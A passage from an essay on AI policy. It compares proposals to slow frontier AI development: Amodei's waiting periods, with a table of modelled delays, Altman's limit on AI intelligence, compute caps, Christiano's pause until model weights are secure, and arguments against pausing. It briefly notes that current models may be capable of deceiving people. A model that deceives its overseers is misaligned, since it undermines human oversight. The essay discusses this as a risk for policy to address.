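| 60–90-day waiting period | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, throughout takeoff | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, throughout takeoff | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The last figure is low because research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Lifland suspects the model somewhat underestimates this figure. The figures for the longer waiting period assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improves its model a little every week might never trigger it. The company can also keep using its previous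 model for research during the waiting period.

Five extra months would help a lot in a takeoff that would otherwise last six, but much less if making a superintelligence safe takes years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so waiting 14 days after each would add twelve weeks. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50 when the only safe thing was to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

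Altman wants a different kind of limit. In the December podcast that Sanders describes, he called for governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand AI and predict the future reasonably well. He wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. He considered these limits more important than letting everybody use new models before companies use them for automated research. He doesn't think the limit on intelligence has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

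A limit on how intelligent AI may become would address the danger more directly than a waiting period, which only delays it. But regulators would need a way to compare AI's intelligence with people's, and forecasters don't even agree on a threshold for superintelligence. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips and monitoring how companies use them, without judging how intelligent or well-intentioned a model is.

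### Pausing until the secrets are safe

Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their research secrets, so that they keep the option to slow down later. Suppose a company sees, halfway through an intelligence explosion, that its models are becoming dangerous. If China has already stolen the weights or the methods, the explosion can continue there even if the company stops. Knowing this, the company might not dare to stop.

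The risk of theft is real. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) cites a break-in at OpenAI in July, when a security start-up called Hacktron took over two employees' accounts. Getting into an account is much easier than copying the weights of a large model. Research secrets may be easier to steal than weights, since a description of how to train a model takes up far less space than the model. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and maybe the weights too.

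Competition from foreign rivals is also the most common argument against pausing. If American companies stop, Chinese ones can catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Christiano's argument is a good reply while security is poor, because a lead offers little protection if rivals can steal it. The reply gets weaker as security improves, and Christiano would then let progress resume.

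The AI Futures Project wants to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland thinks pausing first would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the time would have been useless in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but that researchers could learn an enormous amount from current models. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in America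 alone could not be enough. Companies might be able to provide the necessary time themselves if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, it would take an international agreement.

### The case against pausing now

Some people fear that AI development would not recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace of AI Impacts finds this fear strange. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a burning person refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable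 as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Grace is probably right about a permanent stop, since the chips, the published research and most of the researchers would still exist. wolajacy's point about investment is more plausible for a delay of some years. Whether such a delay would be good or bad depends on how dangerous one thinks the present course is.

A pause could also concentrate power. Whoever enforces it decides which companies may train which models, and the companies that already have the strongest models keep their lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar listed exclusive access to the most useful capabilities as one factor that would make a coup more likely. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring companies to share access to their existing models and dividing the power to enforce the pause. But a fast takeoff inside one company would also concentrate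 power, probably more than a pause would.

Patel reports that Ege Erdil, in his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, gave another reason to wait, arguing that it was too early for a pause because people "still won't understand what's at stake". A pause without public understanding might not last, and governments might waste the extra time. Waiting seems to carry little risk on Erdil's long timelines, but if Kokotajlo's much shorter ones are right, a pause might no longer be possible by the time events convince most people. Both agreed that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China now.
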